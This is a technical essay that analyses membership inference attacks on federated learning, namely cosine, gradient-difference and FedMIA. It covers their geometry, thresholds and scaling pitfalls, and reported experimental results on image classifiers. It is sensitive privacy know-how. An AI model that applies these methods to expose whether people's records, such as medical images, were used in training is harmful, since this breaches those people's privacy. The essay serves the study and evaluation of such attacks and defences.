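The effective dimension equals $d$ when all $d$ variances are equal, and falls quickly when a few directions dominate. For example, if a model has a million parameters, with half of the variance spread evenly over ten directions and the other half evenly over the whole space, the effective dimension is only about 40. Against an average of 1,000 records, the cosine then separates members from non-members by 0.2 standard deviations, which is close to useless.

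The information is still present, but the ten strong directions mask the rest. A test that divides the component along each direction by its spread would reduce their influence and recover a separation of about 32. Azize and Basu build this correction into a covariance attack in *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, the published version of their work, and report that it improves on the plain product. They had already shown that the two tests are equally powerful only when all variances are equal.

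A poor result for the cosine therefore does not prove that an update is safe. But the correction requires inverting an estimated covariance matrix. For a model with a million parameters, this matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, and the attacker needs more than a million reference records to make the estimate invertible. Using fewer directions would require fewer records, but the attacker would still need data that resembles the client's to learn which directions are dominant.

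Extra parameters help the attacker only if they add new directions in which gradients can vary. Li, Li and Ribeiro found that their attacks worked better as they made the same architecture more overparameterised. This is consistent with the effective dimension growing with the network, but it does not show that the effective dimension is close to the parameter count.

### Directions that records share

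Real gradients have some average direction. If they were isotropic, they would average to zero, and a step along the average would not improve the model on new records. Any direction that all records share appears in the update whether or not the target is a member.

Suppose every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.01 because of one shared direction, and the client averages 1,000 of them. The shared parts add up while the individual parts largely cancel, so a non-member's cosine with the update rises from 0 to about 0.095, and a member's rises from 0.032 to about 0.105. The gap shrinks from 0.032 to less than 0.01, while the spread is still about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a million dimensions, the gap is therefore about 9 times the spread instead of 32, which is still plenty for ranking records. But an attacker who treated any cosine well above zero as a sign of membership would flag every record.

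Subtracting the average gradient would fix this, and the reference person in the attack by Dwork and colleagues serves much the same purpose. An attacker without reference data has no average to subtract, but a server can compare clients instead, as Zhu and colleagues do. They score each client's update by its similarity to the target's gradient, so a direction common to all clients raises every score equally.

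Records with the same label share more than a general direction, and the last layer of a classifier shows why. This layer turns a list of features $h$ into one score per class. With the usual loss, the gradient of the weight that links feature $k$ to class $j$ is $(p_j - y_j)h_k$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The cosine between two such gradients splits into two factors:

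$$\cos(g, g') = \cos(p-y,\; p'-y') \cdot \cos(h, h').$$

For two records of the same class, the first factor is at least 1/2. If the model gives the true class probability $1-q$ for one record and $1-q'$ for the other, the error vectors have entries $-q$ and $-q'$ at that class and no negative entries elsewhere, so their dot product is at least $qq'$. Their lengths are at most $\sqrt{2}\,q$ and $\sqrt{2}\,q'$, so the cosine is at least 1/2. The second factor is also usually positive, because networks such as AlexNet set negative features to zero. In this layer, two images of the same class therefore have orthogonal gradients only if they share no active features.

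The alignment is even stronger at the start of training. An untrained model gives every class about the same probability, so the error vector depends only on the label, and the first factor is almost exactly 1 for two records of the same class. As the model learns, its remaining errors differ more from picture to picture, which is one reason to expect orthogonality late in training.

Earlier layers have no such lower bound and may come much closer to orthogonality, so an attacker gains from choosing the layer well. The overall cosine distributions for CIFAR-100 would not reveal the similarity between same-class gradients, because with 100 equally large classes only about one random pair in 100 shares a label. But a client with 1,000 random CIFAR-100 pictures holds about ten of the target's class. If each of their gradients has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, the ten together add as much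 to the target gradient's inner product with the update as the target's own gradient would. A non-member then scores about as high as the orthogonal theory predicts for a member. A member would still score higher, because its own gradient adds to the contributions of the nine other records of its class. The attacker can allow for this only by knowing roughly how many records of each class the client holds.

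### Small gradients

The derivation gave every gradient the same length, which a trained model does not. If the gradients are orthogonal but have different lengths $L_1, \dots, L_n$, the cosine of member $i$ with the update is

$$\frac{L_i}{\sqrt{L_1^2 + \dots + L_n^2}}.$$

A record that the model already fits well has small errors $p_j - y_j$, and so a short gradient. If that gradient is a tenth of the typical length, the record's cosine is also a tenth of what it would otherwise be, and a separation of 32 drops to 3.2. In the table above, that drop cuts the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1% from all to about half. Shrinking all the gradients together changes nothing, because the cosine ignores overall scale, so the records that the attack misses are those that the model fits better than the client's other records.

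The cosine should do best on records that the model still fits poorly, whereas other attacks treat a small gradient or a low loss as the sign of a member. Using a different attack on large fine-tuned image classifiers, Tobaben, Pradhan and colleagues found in *Understanding Practical Membership Privacy of Deep Learning* that large gradients at the end of training correlated strongly with a record's vulnerability. Their result supports the pattern but does not test the geometry, because their attack does not depend on orthogonality.

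Training to convergence can also remove the trace. At a minimum of the client's own loss, its per-record gradients cancel and their average is zero. If there are 1,000 gradients of equal length, they cancel when the average cosine between pairs is only about −0.001. Every pair would look orthogonal on a plot, but the update would contain no trace of any record. A client in a federation seldom reaches this point because the server keeps moving the model towards other clients' data. A small batch also prevents most of the cancellation, since it leaves out most of the gradients that would balance the ones in it.

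### Local steps

Under FedAvg, the attacker has the target's gradient only at the client's starting parameters. Call the sum of one record's gradients over all its local steps that record's contribution. If contributions are orthogonal and equally long, and the starting gradient makes an angle $\theta$ with the record's own contribution, a member's cosine with the update becomes

$$\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{n}},$$

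once the attacker has flipped the update's sign, since training moves against the gradient. Azize and Basu derived the same loss for an attacker who tests a slightly wrong record, and a gradient from the wrong parameters is a mistake of the same kind. With a few small steps, $\theta$ stays close to zero and little changes. After hundreds of steps, the record's gradient may have turned a long way, and if $\cos\theta$ has fallen to 0.1, a separation of 32 is down to 3.2. The orthogonality argument compares different records at one set of parameters, so it does not predict how far one record's gradient turns as the parameters change.

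FedAvg also changes the number of records in the sum. When a FedSGD client sends the gradient of a batch of 50, each record's gradient has a cosine of 0.14 with the sum. If the client holds 600 records and runs FedAvg over all of them, that cosine is at most about 0.04, even if the gradients do not change direction.

Watching more rounds should help to make up for this. $T$ rounds would multiply the separation by $\sqrt{T}$ if each gave independent evidence about the client's data. Leemann and colleagues tested five consecutive training steps and saw a small gain over a single step on CIFAR-10, and almost none on shopping and income data. The average gradient changed so little between steps that the attacker mostly saw the same evidence. Rounds further apart would differ more, but an attacker who treats them as independent will be overconfident.

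## The cosine attack and the gradient-difference attack

*Effective passive membership inference attacks in federated learning against overparameterized models* gives two ways for an attacker to look for one record's gradient in a client's update when that update is a sum of nearly orthogonal gradients. The cosine attack measures the angle between the target record's gradient and the update. The gradient-difference attack subtracts the gradient from the update and checks whether the result is shorter. The two tests are almost the same, but they require the attacker to know different things.

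### What the attacker does

The preparation is the same for both:

1. Save the parameters $w_t$ that the server sends to the client.
2. Save the client's reply. If it is a gradient, call it $u$. If it is a new set of parameters $w^k_{t+1}$, compute $u = w_t - w^k_{t+1}$.
3. Compute the target record's gradient at the saved parameters, $g = \nabla \ell(w_t; x, y)$.

The order of subtraction in step 2 matters. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so subtracting the old parameters from the new ones would give members negative cosines. This mistake is easy to make because the terminology is loose. Zhao and colleagues, for example, call the new parameters minus the old ones a "gradient" when describing a different attack that reconstructs images.

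The cosine attack then computes $\cos(g,u)$ and labels the record a member if the result reaches a threshold $\gamma$. Zhao and colleagues require a cosine significantly above zero. According to Bai and colleagues, the attacker sets $\gamma$ beforehand from non-members' scores.

The gradient-difference attack computes

$$\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u-g\rVert^2$$

and labels the record a member if the result is positive.

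Neither attack requires any training. Each needs one gradient computation per target record per round. To compute the gradients later, an attacker only has to store two lists of numbers per round. For the 26-million-parameter network in Kuehne-Schlinkert's tests, these lists take up about 210 MB per round at four bytes per number.

The survey by Bai and colleagues gives formulas for both attacks that sum over all possible labels of the record. In the cosine formula this is harmless enough, because the sum counts how many labels give a cosine above the threshold, which amounts to trying every label. In the gradient-difference formula the sum is inside the norm, so an attacker who implemented it as written would subtract the gradients for all the labels at once. If a model with ten classes gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly, the ten gradients add up to −80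 times the true label's gradient. Subtracting that sum lengthens the update even more for a member than for a non-member. The orthogonality argument applies only if the attacker subtracts the gradient for the true label alone, which is how Zhao and colleagues describe the attack.

### Zero as a threshold

The appeal of the gradient-difference attack is that it comes with a threshold. Write $S$ for a plain sum of gradients and expand the square:

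$$\lVert S-g\rVert^2 = \lVert S\rVert^2 - 2\,S\cdot g + \lVert g\rVert^2,$$

so that

$$\lVert S\rVert^2 - \lVert S-g\rVert^2 = 2\,S\cdot g - \lVert g\rVert^2.$$

This holds for any two vectors. We now assume that all the gradients are orthogonal. If the target is a member, $g$ is the only term of $S$ that contributes to $S \cdot g$, so $S \cdot g = \lVert g\rVert^2$ and the score is $+\lVert g\rVert^2$. If the target is a non-member, $S \cdot g$ is zero and the score is $-\lVert g\rVert^2$. A threshold of zero is midway between the two scores for every record, and the attacker needs no data to set it.

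Zhao and colleagues explain the result with a rotation. They rotate the axes so that each gradient lies along its own axis, which leaves all lengths unchanged. Subtracting a member's gradient from the gradient sum then sets one coordinate to zero and shortens the sum, while subtracting a non-member's gradient makes a zero coordinate nonzero and lengthens it.

Suppose a client has three records with gradients $a = (3,0,0,0)$, $b = (0,2,0,0)$ and $c = (0,0,1,0)$. Their sum is $S = (3,2,1,0)$, with squared length 14. A non-member has the gradient $f = (0,0,0,2)$.

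| Gradient subtracted | Remainder | Squared length of remainder | Score | Cosine with $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (member) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 5 | +9 | 0.80 |
| $b$ (member) | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 10 | +4 | 0.53 |
| $c$ (member) | (3, 2, 0, 0) | 13 | +1 | 0.27 |
| $f$ (non-member) | (3, 2, 1, −2) | 18 | −4 | 0 |

Both attacks get all four records right. If we replace $f$ with a non-member that overlaps $a$ a little, $e = (1,0,0,2)$, the angle between $e$ and $a$ is still 63 degrees. But subtracting $e$ from $S$ leaves $(2,2,1,-2)$, with squared length 13, so the gradient-difference attack wrongly flags $e$ as a member with a score of +1, the same as the real member $c$. The cosine attack does no better, since $e$ has a higher cosine with the sum (0.36) than $c$ does (0.27).

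In this tiny example the overlap had to be fairly large, but when a client has many records, small overlaps can add up to a positive score for a non-member. If all gradients have the same length, the score is positive when the target's cosines with the client's records add up to more than 1/2. For 1,000 records, an average cosine just above 0.0005 is enough. With an average cosine of 0.01, as in the earlier example of a shared direction, a non-member scores about $+19\lVert g\rVert^2$ and a member about $+21\lVert g\rVert^2$, so the zero threshold classifies both as members. The attacker could raise the threshold to $20\lVert g\rVert^2$, but only after seeing some non-members' scores, and the zero threshold was supposed to make such reference data unnecessary.

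An older attack by Melis and colleagues, which Bai and colleagues place in the same family, had a similar problem. It works on models with an embedding layer, which keeps a separate row of parameters for each word. Two texts with no words in common change different rows, so their gradients in that layer are exactly orthogonal, even in low dimensions. One participant compares consecutive global models and subtracts its own contribution to see which rows changed. This detected text and location records when batches were small and only two parties took part. False positives rose sharply with larger batches, which contain more candidate words, because other people's texts can then supply all the words of a text that nobody trained on. Li, Li and Ribeiro removed the need for an embedding layer by relying on approximate orthogonality, which image classifiers can offer too, but overlap can still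 defeat the test.

### One inner product, two cut-offs

The gradient-difference score is positive when $u \cdot g$ exceeds $\lVert g\rVert^2/2$. Dividing both sides by the two lengths turns this into a condition on the cosine:

$$\cos(g,u) > \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\lVert u\rVert}.$$

The gradient-difference attack is therefore a cosine attack with a different cut-off for each record. For a sum of 1,000 orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cut-off is 0.016, halfway between the expected cosines of a non-member (0) and a member (0.032).

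Halfway is a natural place for a threshold, but a poor one for an attacker who wants few false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves separated by $\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations, as in the earlier derivation, the zero threshold wrongly flags a share $\Phi(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d/n})$ of non-members and misses the same share of members. For a client with 1,000 records:

| Effective dimension | Separation | FPR at zero threshold | TPR at zero threshold |
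|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 44% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 31% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 6% | 94% |
| 38,000 | 6.2 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The data-free threshold therefore reaches an FPR of 0.1% only when gradients vary in at least about 38 independent directions per record in the sum. With fewer directions, the attacker has to raise the threshold, and must know how widely non-members' scores spread to choose the new one.

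The two cut-offs also differ on easy records, those the model already fits well and which therefore have short gradients. The spread of a non-member's cosine does not depend on the length of its gradient, so a single cosine threshold gives every non-member the same chance of a false alarm. The gradient-difference cut-off is lower for shorter gradients. In a million dimensions, a typical non-member has almost no chance of crossing it, but one whose gradient is a tenth of the typical length crosses it about 6% of the time. Its false alarms are therefore mostly easy records. However, it also finds about 94% of the members with gradients this short, while a cosine threshold set at an FPR of 0.1% finds about half.

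### The scale problem

The analysis above assumes that the attacker sees the plain sum $S$, but clients don't send it in practice. A FedSGD client divides the sum by the number of records, and a FedAvg client sends a change in parameters, whose size also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes.

For an average of $n$ orthogonal gradients, $u \cdot g$ is $\lVert g\rVert^2/n$ for a member, and the score becomes

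$$\left(\frac{2}{n} - 1\right)\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

This is negative for any $n$ above 2, because the attacker subtracts the whole gradient from an update that contains only $1/n$ of it.

The earlier FedAvg client trains locally on 600 records, making 20 passes through them in batches of 50. With a learning rate of 0.1, each record's gradient enters the update 20 times, each time with weight 0.1/50. If a record's gradient stayed the same throughout, the update would contain 0.04 times that gradient.

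| What the attacker subtracts the gradient from | Member's score | Non-member's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gradients | +1 | −1 |
| Average over a batch of 50 | −0.96 | −1 |
| FedAvg update, old parameters minus new | −0.92 | −1 |
| FedAvg update, new parameters minus old | −1.08 | −1 |

The scores are in units of $\lVert g\rVert^2$. Only in the first row does a zero threshold find any members.

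The second and third rows show a worse problem. Without scaling, the score is close to $-\lVert g\rVert^2$ for every record, so ranking records by score mostly ranks them by gradient length. In the third row, a non-member with a gradient 10% shorter than a member's would score −0.81, above the member's −0.92. But a short gradient can itself be a sign of membership. Ninghui Li, one of the three designers of the attacks, lists it as a separate signal in the keynote talk *Membership Inference Attacks against Classifiers* (2023). An unscaled gradient-difference attack can therefore reach a respectable AUC without using orthogonality, and the AUC would not reveal the problem.

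Zhao and colleagues explain the test on a plain sum. The formula in the survey by Bai and colleagues subtracts the whole gradient from the client's update. Neither account has a scaling factor, so an implementation for real updates has to supply one. The repair is to subtract $\alpha g$ instead of $g$, where $\alpha$ is the attacker's estimate of the weight $\beta$ with which a member's gradient enters the update. With orthogonal gradients the scores become

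$$\alpha(2\beta - \alpha)\lVert g\rVert^2 \quad\text{for a member and}\quad -\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2 \quad\text{for a non-member.}$$

A perfect estimate restores the symmetry around zero. If the estimate is more than twice the true value, the expected score of a member becomes negative and the attack misses most members. An estimate that is too low does less harm, but it moves the cut-off down into the random variation of the non-members. In the last row of the earlier error table, halving $\alpha$ raises the FPR from 0.1% to about 6%.

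Under FedSGD, $\beta$ is one over the number of records in the average. A server that weights clients by their record counts knows this number if the clients use all their data, but an eavesdropper may have to guess it. Under FedAvg, the attacker also needs the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes. These may still be insufficient, because the client's training shrinks the gradients and changes their direction. If the gradients retain on average only 40% of their starting strength along $g$, the true weight in the example is 0.016. An attacker who subtracts 0.04 of the gradient then overestimates the weight by a factor of 2.5 and labels a typical member a non-member. The amount of shrinkage also differs between records.

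The attacker can't avoid the guess by choosing whichever $\alpha$ shortens the update most, because every record would then pass. That choice, $\alpha = u\cdot g/\lVert g\rVert^2$, reduces the squared length by $(u\cdot g)^2/\lVert g\rVert^2$, which is never negative.

The cosine attack avoids the scale problem because it divides by the length of the update. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\cos(g, \lambda u) = \cos(g, u).$$

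Averaging, a constant learning rate and a client that sends only half of its update all leave the cosine unchanged. Long local training and optimisers that scale each parameter separately do affect it, because they change the update's direction. The cosine also depends on the number of records, $n$, since its expected value for a member is $1/\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who knows $n$ could use half of that value as the threshold, again without needing non-members. But this threshold relies on orthogonal gradients of equal length and, like the zero threshold, balances the two kinds of error. In both attacks, the threshold therefore has to come either from knowledge of how the client trained or from the scores of non-members.

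### Several rounds

Bai and colleagues give both scores for a single round. They credit Zhu and colleagues, one of the groups that later built on these attacks, with extending the idea across multiple rounds.

How to combine rounds depends on the protocol. In each round, the attacker must recompute the target's gradient at that round's parameters. Under FedAvg with full passes, a member contributes to every update, so averaging the target's cosines across rounds makes sense. Summing raw gradient-difference scores would give the most weight to rounds in which the target's gradient is largest. These tend to be early rounds, when gradients of the same class are most alike. Li expects gradients to be orthogonal only in later rounds.

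Under FedSGD with small batches, averaging the cosine over rounds can lose most of the signal. Suppose a client with 600 records sends the average gradient of 50 of them per round, and goes through all its data in 12 rounds. Each member is used in one round. If the effective dimension is 10,000, the cosine between the member's gradient and the client's update in that round is 0.14, with chance variation of about 0.01. Averaging over all 12 rounds reduces the separation from about 14 standard deviations to 4. A majority vote over 12 gradient-difference tests would be worse, because even a perfect test would be positive in only one round, so the vote would classify the member as a non-member.

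Taking the highest of the 12 cosines works much better in this case. A non-member's highest would typically be around 0.016, far below 0.14. But each non-member now has 12 chances to cross the threshold by luck, so the false-positive rate can grow up to twelvefold unless the attacker raises the threshold.

### The original experiments

Bai and colleagues report that in tests by Li, Li and Ribeiro, the cosines of members and non-members each formed roughly a bell curve, with clearly different averages. The orthogonal model predicts this pattern, which justifies using a threshold but doesn't establish the shape of the far tail.

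According to the abstract, the attacks are "often little impacted by existing and proposed defenses". The word "often" allows for cases where a defence did help, but Bai and colleagues omit that qualification in their survey and call the attacks effective and robust under privacy protection mechanisms. In his October 2023 keynote, several months after the attack paper appeared, Li still listed how well defences work against the most confident membership inferences among the open questions. A defence can remove the few confident identifications that do the most harm while barely changing an attack's average accuracy, or it can lower the average accuracy and leave those identifications in place.

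Li also warned that a very simple baseline, which labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly, is hard to beat on measures of average performance. The CIFAR-100 model that Chang and colleagues tested had 100% accuracy on training pictures and 34% on new ones, so this baseline would be right 83% of the time on a balanced test set, without using gradients or updates. 80% accuracy from a cosine attack on such a model would be no evidence that the geometry adds anything.

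Li, Li and Ribeiro found that their attacks improved with more overparameterisation. They kept the architecture fixed, which was a sensible control. If they had compared AlexNet with a larger network of another design, a difference in attack performance could have come from the kinds of layers or the depth.

Even with a fixed architecture, an experimenter can raise the number of parameters per training record either by widening each layer while keeping the same sequence of layers, or by training an unchanged network on fewer records. The abstract's description fits both methods, which have different side effects.

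With fewer records, each gradient is a larger part of the update, as the theory requires, but the model also usually generalises less well. If its accuracy on new pictures drops from 60% to 40% while training accuracy stays at 100%, the simple baseline's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and this improvement doesn't depend on orthogonality. Widening the layers doesn't change the number of records, but it can change how closely the model fits the training data and how much the gradients of different records overlap. The geometric explanation therefore predicts a positive correlation, but more overfitting could also produce one.

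The size of the effect would be more informative than its direction. If the effective dimension grows in proportion to the parameter count, quadrupling the number of parameters per record should double the separation. If the separation started at 1, the cosine attack's AUC would rise from 0.76 to 0.92, and its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would rise from 1.8% to about 14%. There is no reason to expect the same pattern from an attack that uses only the model's loss, so running one on the same models would help to distinguish the two explanations.

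## How the attacks perform when other groups test them

Running a loss-based attack on the same models is one way to separate the geometric explanation from plain overfitting. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2025, when they tested the cosine and gradient-difference attacks alongside their own attack, FedMIA. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, in federations of ten clients over 300 rounds. Each client held either 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100 or 1,500 from DermNet, a collection of skin-disease photographs in 23 classes. The table gives the share of members each attack found at an FPR of 0.1%, with the AUC in brackets.

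| Attack | AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | AlexNet, DermNet | ResNet18, DermNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, one round | 0.18% (0.58) | 0.36% (0.67) | 0.27% (0.68) | 0.27% (0.51) |
| Loss, many rounds | 25.3% (0.82) | 16.8% (0.73) | 22.8% (0.94) | 32.2% (0.52) |
| Gradient length | 0.14% (0.51) | 0.26% (0.55) | 0.13% (0.50) | 0.06% (0.48) |
| Cosine, one round | 7.26% (0.78) | 5.48% (0.80) | 9.53% (0.74) | 0.73% (0.59) |
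| Cosine, averaged over rounds | 54.66% (0.85) | 44.02% (0.85) | 41.0% (0.85) | 19.93% (0.63) |
| Gradient difference | 20.52% (0.61) | 15.06% (0.65) | 5.6% (0.89) | 17.93% (0.66) |
| FedMIA with loss | 53.78% (0.90) | 57.36% (0.84) | 48.23% (0.91) | 35.6% (0.64) |
| FedMIA with cosine | 66.98% (0.89) | 68.74% (0.89) | 62.27% (0.87) | 31.8% (0.62) |

In a single round on AlexNet with CIFAR-100, the attack using the loss found hardly more members than guessing would, while the one using the cosine found 7.26%. Most of the non-members were other clients' training pictures, which the shared model had also learned, so overfitting did little to separate them from the target client's pictures. The update still separated them, which favours the geometric explanation.

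Ranking records by gradient length performed close to guessing in all four settings, so the gradient-difference attack's 20.52% can't have come from such a ranking, which is mostly what an unscaled version of the attack would produce. The attack's AUC of 0.61 is almost exactly what an attack would get if it identified a fifth of the members and could not tell the rest from non-members.

The geometry doesn't fully explain the gap between members and non-members, though. On ResNet18 with CIFAR-100, the members' average cosine was about 0.03 higher. If gradients were orthogonal, a client with 5,000 records could produce a gap of at most $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014. So the members' gradients probably also overlapped more with one another than with the non-members' gradients.

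The attacks were weakest against ResNet18 trained on DermNet. The averaged cosine found less than half as many members as on CIFAR-100, and the one-round cosine found almost none. A DermNet client held fewer records, which should have made each record easier to detect. The photographs alone can't have caused the drop either, since the averaged cosine found 41% of the members when AlexNet was trained on them.

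Zhu and colleagues also attacked a diffusion model, which generates images. The clients trained for 20 rounds and sent only prompt embeddings, lists of numbers that steer the generator. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the averaged cosine reached an AUC of 0.53 and the gradient-difference attack reached 0.51. On CIFAR-100, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.52. At an FPR of 0.1%, the averaged cosine found 1.8% of the members on both datasets, while the gradient-difference attack found 1.2% on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.7% on CIFAR-100. Under the orthogonality argument, the attacks should perform poorly because an embedding has far fewer entries than the model. The results are weak evidence of how the attacks would perform if clients sent updates to a whole diffusion model.

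### Why the number of rounds matters so much

Averaging the cosine over rounds raised the share of members found on AlexNet with CIFAR-100 from 7.26% to 54.66%, but the AUC rose only from 0.78 to 0.85.

The difference arises because the highest-scoring non-members determine the threshold. At an FPR of 0.1%, only about one non-member in a thousand may score above it. A non-member can have a high cosine by chance in one round but is unlikely to have one repeatedly, so averaging over rounds lowers these extreme scores. A member's average stays high because its own gradient enters every update, as long as the client trains on all its data in every round.

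If members' scores are typically one standard deviation above non-members' in each round, an attack using one round would find only 1.8% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. Combining nine independent rounds would triple the separation and find 46%, and combining sixteen would find 82%.

Real rounds are far from independent. If the scores followed bell curves, the rise in AUC from 0.78 to 0.85 would be about what two independent rounds provide, far less than 300 would. But two equally wide bell curves with an AUC of 0.85 would put only 5% of the members above the threshold, and the actual figure is 55%. The members must therefore differ greatly in how much they stand out. Some stand out in round after round. The 45% that the attack misses outrank a random non-member only about two-thirds of the time.

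Zhu and colleagues report that FedMIA's success rose quickly until about round 200 and then fell by about five percentage points, and that the averaged cosine rose and fell similarly. They suggest that later rounds are less informative. Their learning rate also shrank by 1% per round, to about 5% of its starting value by round 300. By then the model hardly changes from one round to the next, so late rounds mostly repeat the same evidence.

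All of this assumes a client that takes part often. A group of ten hospitals might well include every hospital in every round, but a server that trains a model across phones picks a small share of them each time. For a phone that takes part once, the one-round result of 7.26% is more relevant.

### How FedMIA works

Averaging removes luck, but not a lasting overlap. If a non-member resembles many of the client's pictures, its cosine will be high in every round. FedMIA deals with this by comparing the target client's update with the other clients' updates. In each round, the attacker does the following:

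1. Compute the target record's gradient at the global model, and its cosine with every client's update. The loss version uses the loss on the record instead.
2. Set the target client's cosine aside. Among the others, drop any that lies more than three standard deviations above their mean, since that client may hold the record itself.
3. Fit a normal distribution, with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, to the remaining cosines. It describes how an update scores when the client did not train on the record.
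4. Read off the target client's position $\Phi\big((M_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t\big)$, where $M_t$ is its cosine. This is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below it.

The attacker then averages the positions over all rounds and labels the record a member if the average exceeds a threshold. A non-member's position should average about 0.5, and a clear member's should be close to 1.

The earlier example of a shared direction shows the benefit. The record with the shared direction had a cosine with the update of about 0.095 as a non-member and about 0.105 as a member. For a record without it, the values were 0 and 0.032. No single threshold works for both records, because one low enough to catch the second record when it is a member, at most about 0.032, would also label the first a member when it is not. FedMIA instead compares each record's cosine for the target with the same record's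 cosines for the other clients, which are about 0.095 for the first record and about 0 for the second. A direction common to all clients therefore raises the reference as much as the target's score. With a spread of 0.001, a member's score is far above the reference in both cases.

This comparison serves much the same purpose as shadow models in other attacks, but the attacker doesn't train anything. It raised the share of members found with the averaged cosine from 54.66% to 66.98% on AlexNet with CIFAR-100, and from 44.02% to 68.74% on ResNet18. The gain was even larger when the attack used the loss, from 25.3% to 53.78% on AlexNet, so the method doesn't depend on orthogonal gradients.

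A drawback is that the attacker has to see every client's update separately, which normally only the server can do. The attacker also needs more storage. With the 26-million-parameter network from Kuehne-Schlinkert's tests, saving ten clients' updates and the global model for 300 rounds would take about 350 GB. A server that knows its target records in advance can avoid this storage by computing the cosines as the updates arrive.

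Like averaging cosines, averaging positions works better for FedAvg than for FedSGD with small batches. Each position is at most 1, however high the cosine, so a member that takes part in only one of 12 rounds has an average position of about 0.54. A non-member's average typically differs from 0.5 by more than 0.04.

Zhu and colleagues support the averaging step with a theorem that any record classified as a member using the average is also classified as a member in at least one round at the same threshold. This is true of any average, because an average can't exceed a threshold unless at least one of its terms does. The theorem doesn't limit the number of false alarms, so the case for FedMIA rests on the experiments.

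### An independent re-run

*United We Defend*, from a different group, repeated the attacks in January 2026 as a baseline for a new defence. It also used ten clients, but ran only 100 rounds, and the attacker read every tenth round. The figures are averages over five runs without any defence, again at an FPR of 0.1%, with AUCs in brackets.

| Network and data | Loss, many rounds | Averaged cosine | FedMIA with cosine |
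|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 8.52% (0.61) | 0.34% (0.60) | 1.17% (0.62) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 10.52% (0.65) | 6.44% (0.78) | 12.36% (0.82) |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.68% (0.65) | 7.72% (0.79) | 15.66% (0.83) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.54% (0.61) | 15.78% (0.63) | 22.89% (0.67) |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.84% (0.70) | 32.17% (0.84) | 45.59% (0.88) |
| WideResNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.41% (0.69) | 20.86% (0.84) | 30.66% (0.86) |

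Both groups tested ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, one with ten observations and the other with 300. Their AUCs roughly agree, at 0.78 and 0.85 for the averaged cosine and 0.82 and 0.89 for FedMIA. But with ten observations, the averaged cosine found 6.44% of the members instead of 44.02%, and FedMIA found 12.36% instead of 68.74%. The number of observations could explain much of this gap, since extra rounds mostly help by lowering the scores of the non-members that scored highest by chance. Any mention of a 67% success rate for these attacks should therefore include that it took 300 rounds of observation.

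FedMIA beat the averaged cosine in all six settings, so its advantage over that attack looks solid. Its advantage over the averaged loss does not look solid, because with ResNet18, averaging the loss over rounds found far more members than FedMIA on CIFAR-10 and about as many on Tiny-ImageNet. Also with ResNet18, the averaged cosine did worse than the averaged loss on all three datasets, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found the cosine far ahead on CIFAR-100 with the same network. With WideResNet, another image classifier, the cosine did better than the loss on all three datasets.

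The cosine almost completely fails on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, reaching 0.34% where guessing gives 0.1%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a client with 5,000 pictures holds about 500 of the target's class, compared with 50 for CIFAR-100. Overlap between pictures of the same class would blur the signal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the result with WideResNet on the same pictures is 15.78%.

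The slope attack of Chang and colleagues also did worse than in its original test, finding about 2.2% of the members on CIFAR-100 compared with 12.8%. The original test used a badly overfitted model.

### More clients, more records, longer local training

Zhu and colleagues also varied one condition at a time on CIFAR-100, and measured the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1%.

FedMIA and the averaged loss both found more members as the number of clients grew to 30. This is expected for FedMIA, because more clients give it a better reference. But if the clients divide the whole training set, going from five to 30 also cuts each client's share from 10,000 pictures to about 1,700. The orthogonal model predicts that this alone would raise the separation by a factor of about 2.4. The averaged loss doesn't use the other clients, so its improvement suggests that smaller client datasets, or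 some other change that came with them, contributed to the results.

When each client had more records, FedMIA performed about as well on ResNet18 and better on AlexNet. $\sqrt{d/n}$ predicts that the attack should weaken, since each record makes up a smaller part of the update. It may have held up because a client with more records takes more training steps per round, so the model fits them more closely by the end. The experiment is also hard to interpret because the set-up gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000 records, while the discussion gives 500 to 5,000. Ten clients with 10,000 separate images each would need 100,000 training images, and CIFAR-100 has only 50,000, so something besides the record count must have changed.

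When Zhu and colleagues increased local training from one to nine passes through the client's data per round, FedMIA and the loss attack improved considerably, but the averaged cosine barely improved. The cosine's result is expected because the target's starting gradient becomes a worse guide as local training gets longer. FedMIA uses the same cosine and still improved. Perhaps longer training makes each client's update more distinctive, so the gap to the other clients grows relative to their spread even when the cosine itself does not grow.

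### Who counted as a non-member

An attack's false-positive rate depends on which non-members are used to test it. For non-members, Zhu and colleagues used a tenth of the held-out test pictures and a tenth of every other client's training pictures. For CIFAR-100, that gives 1,000 pictures that no client trained on and 4,500 that other clients trained on.

Including other clients' training data makes the test harder for attacks that rely on overfitting, because the shared model has learned that data too. *United We Defend* shows that when all clients have similar data and none uses a defence, the model's loss on other clients' training pictures is much like its loss on the target client's own.

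For FedMIA, however, insiders are easier to recognise as non-members than outsiders are. The client that owns an insider picture has a high cosine with it, and FedMIA includes that client in the reference. Suppose eight of the nine other clients score around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the owner scores 5. The fitted distribution then has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so a typical non-member score gets a position of about 0.4, which looks less like membership than the 0.5 an outsider would get.

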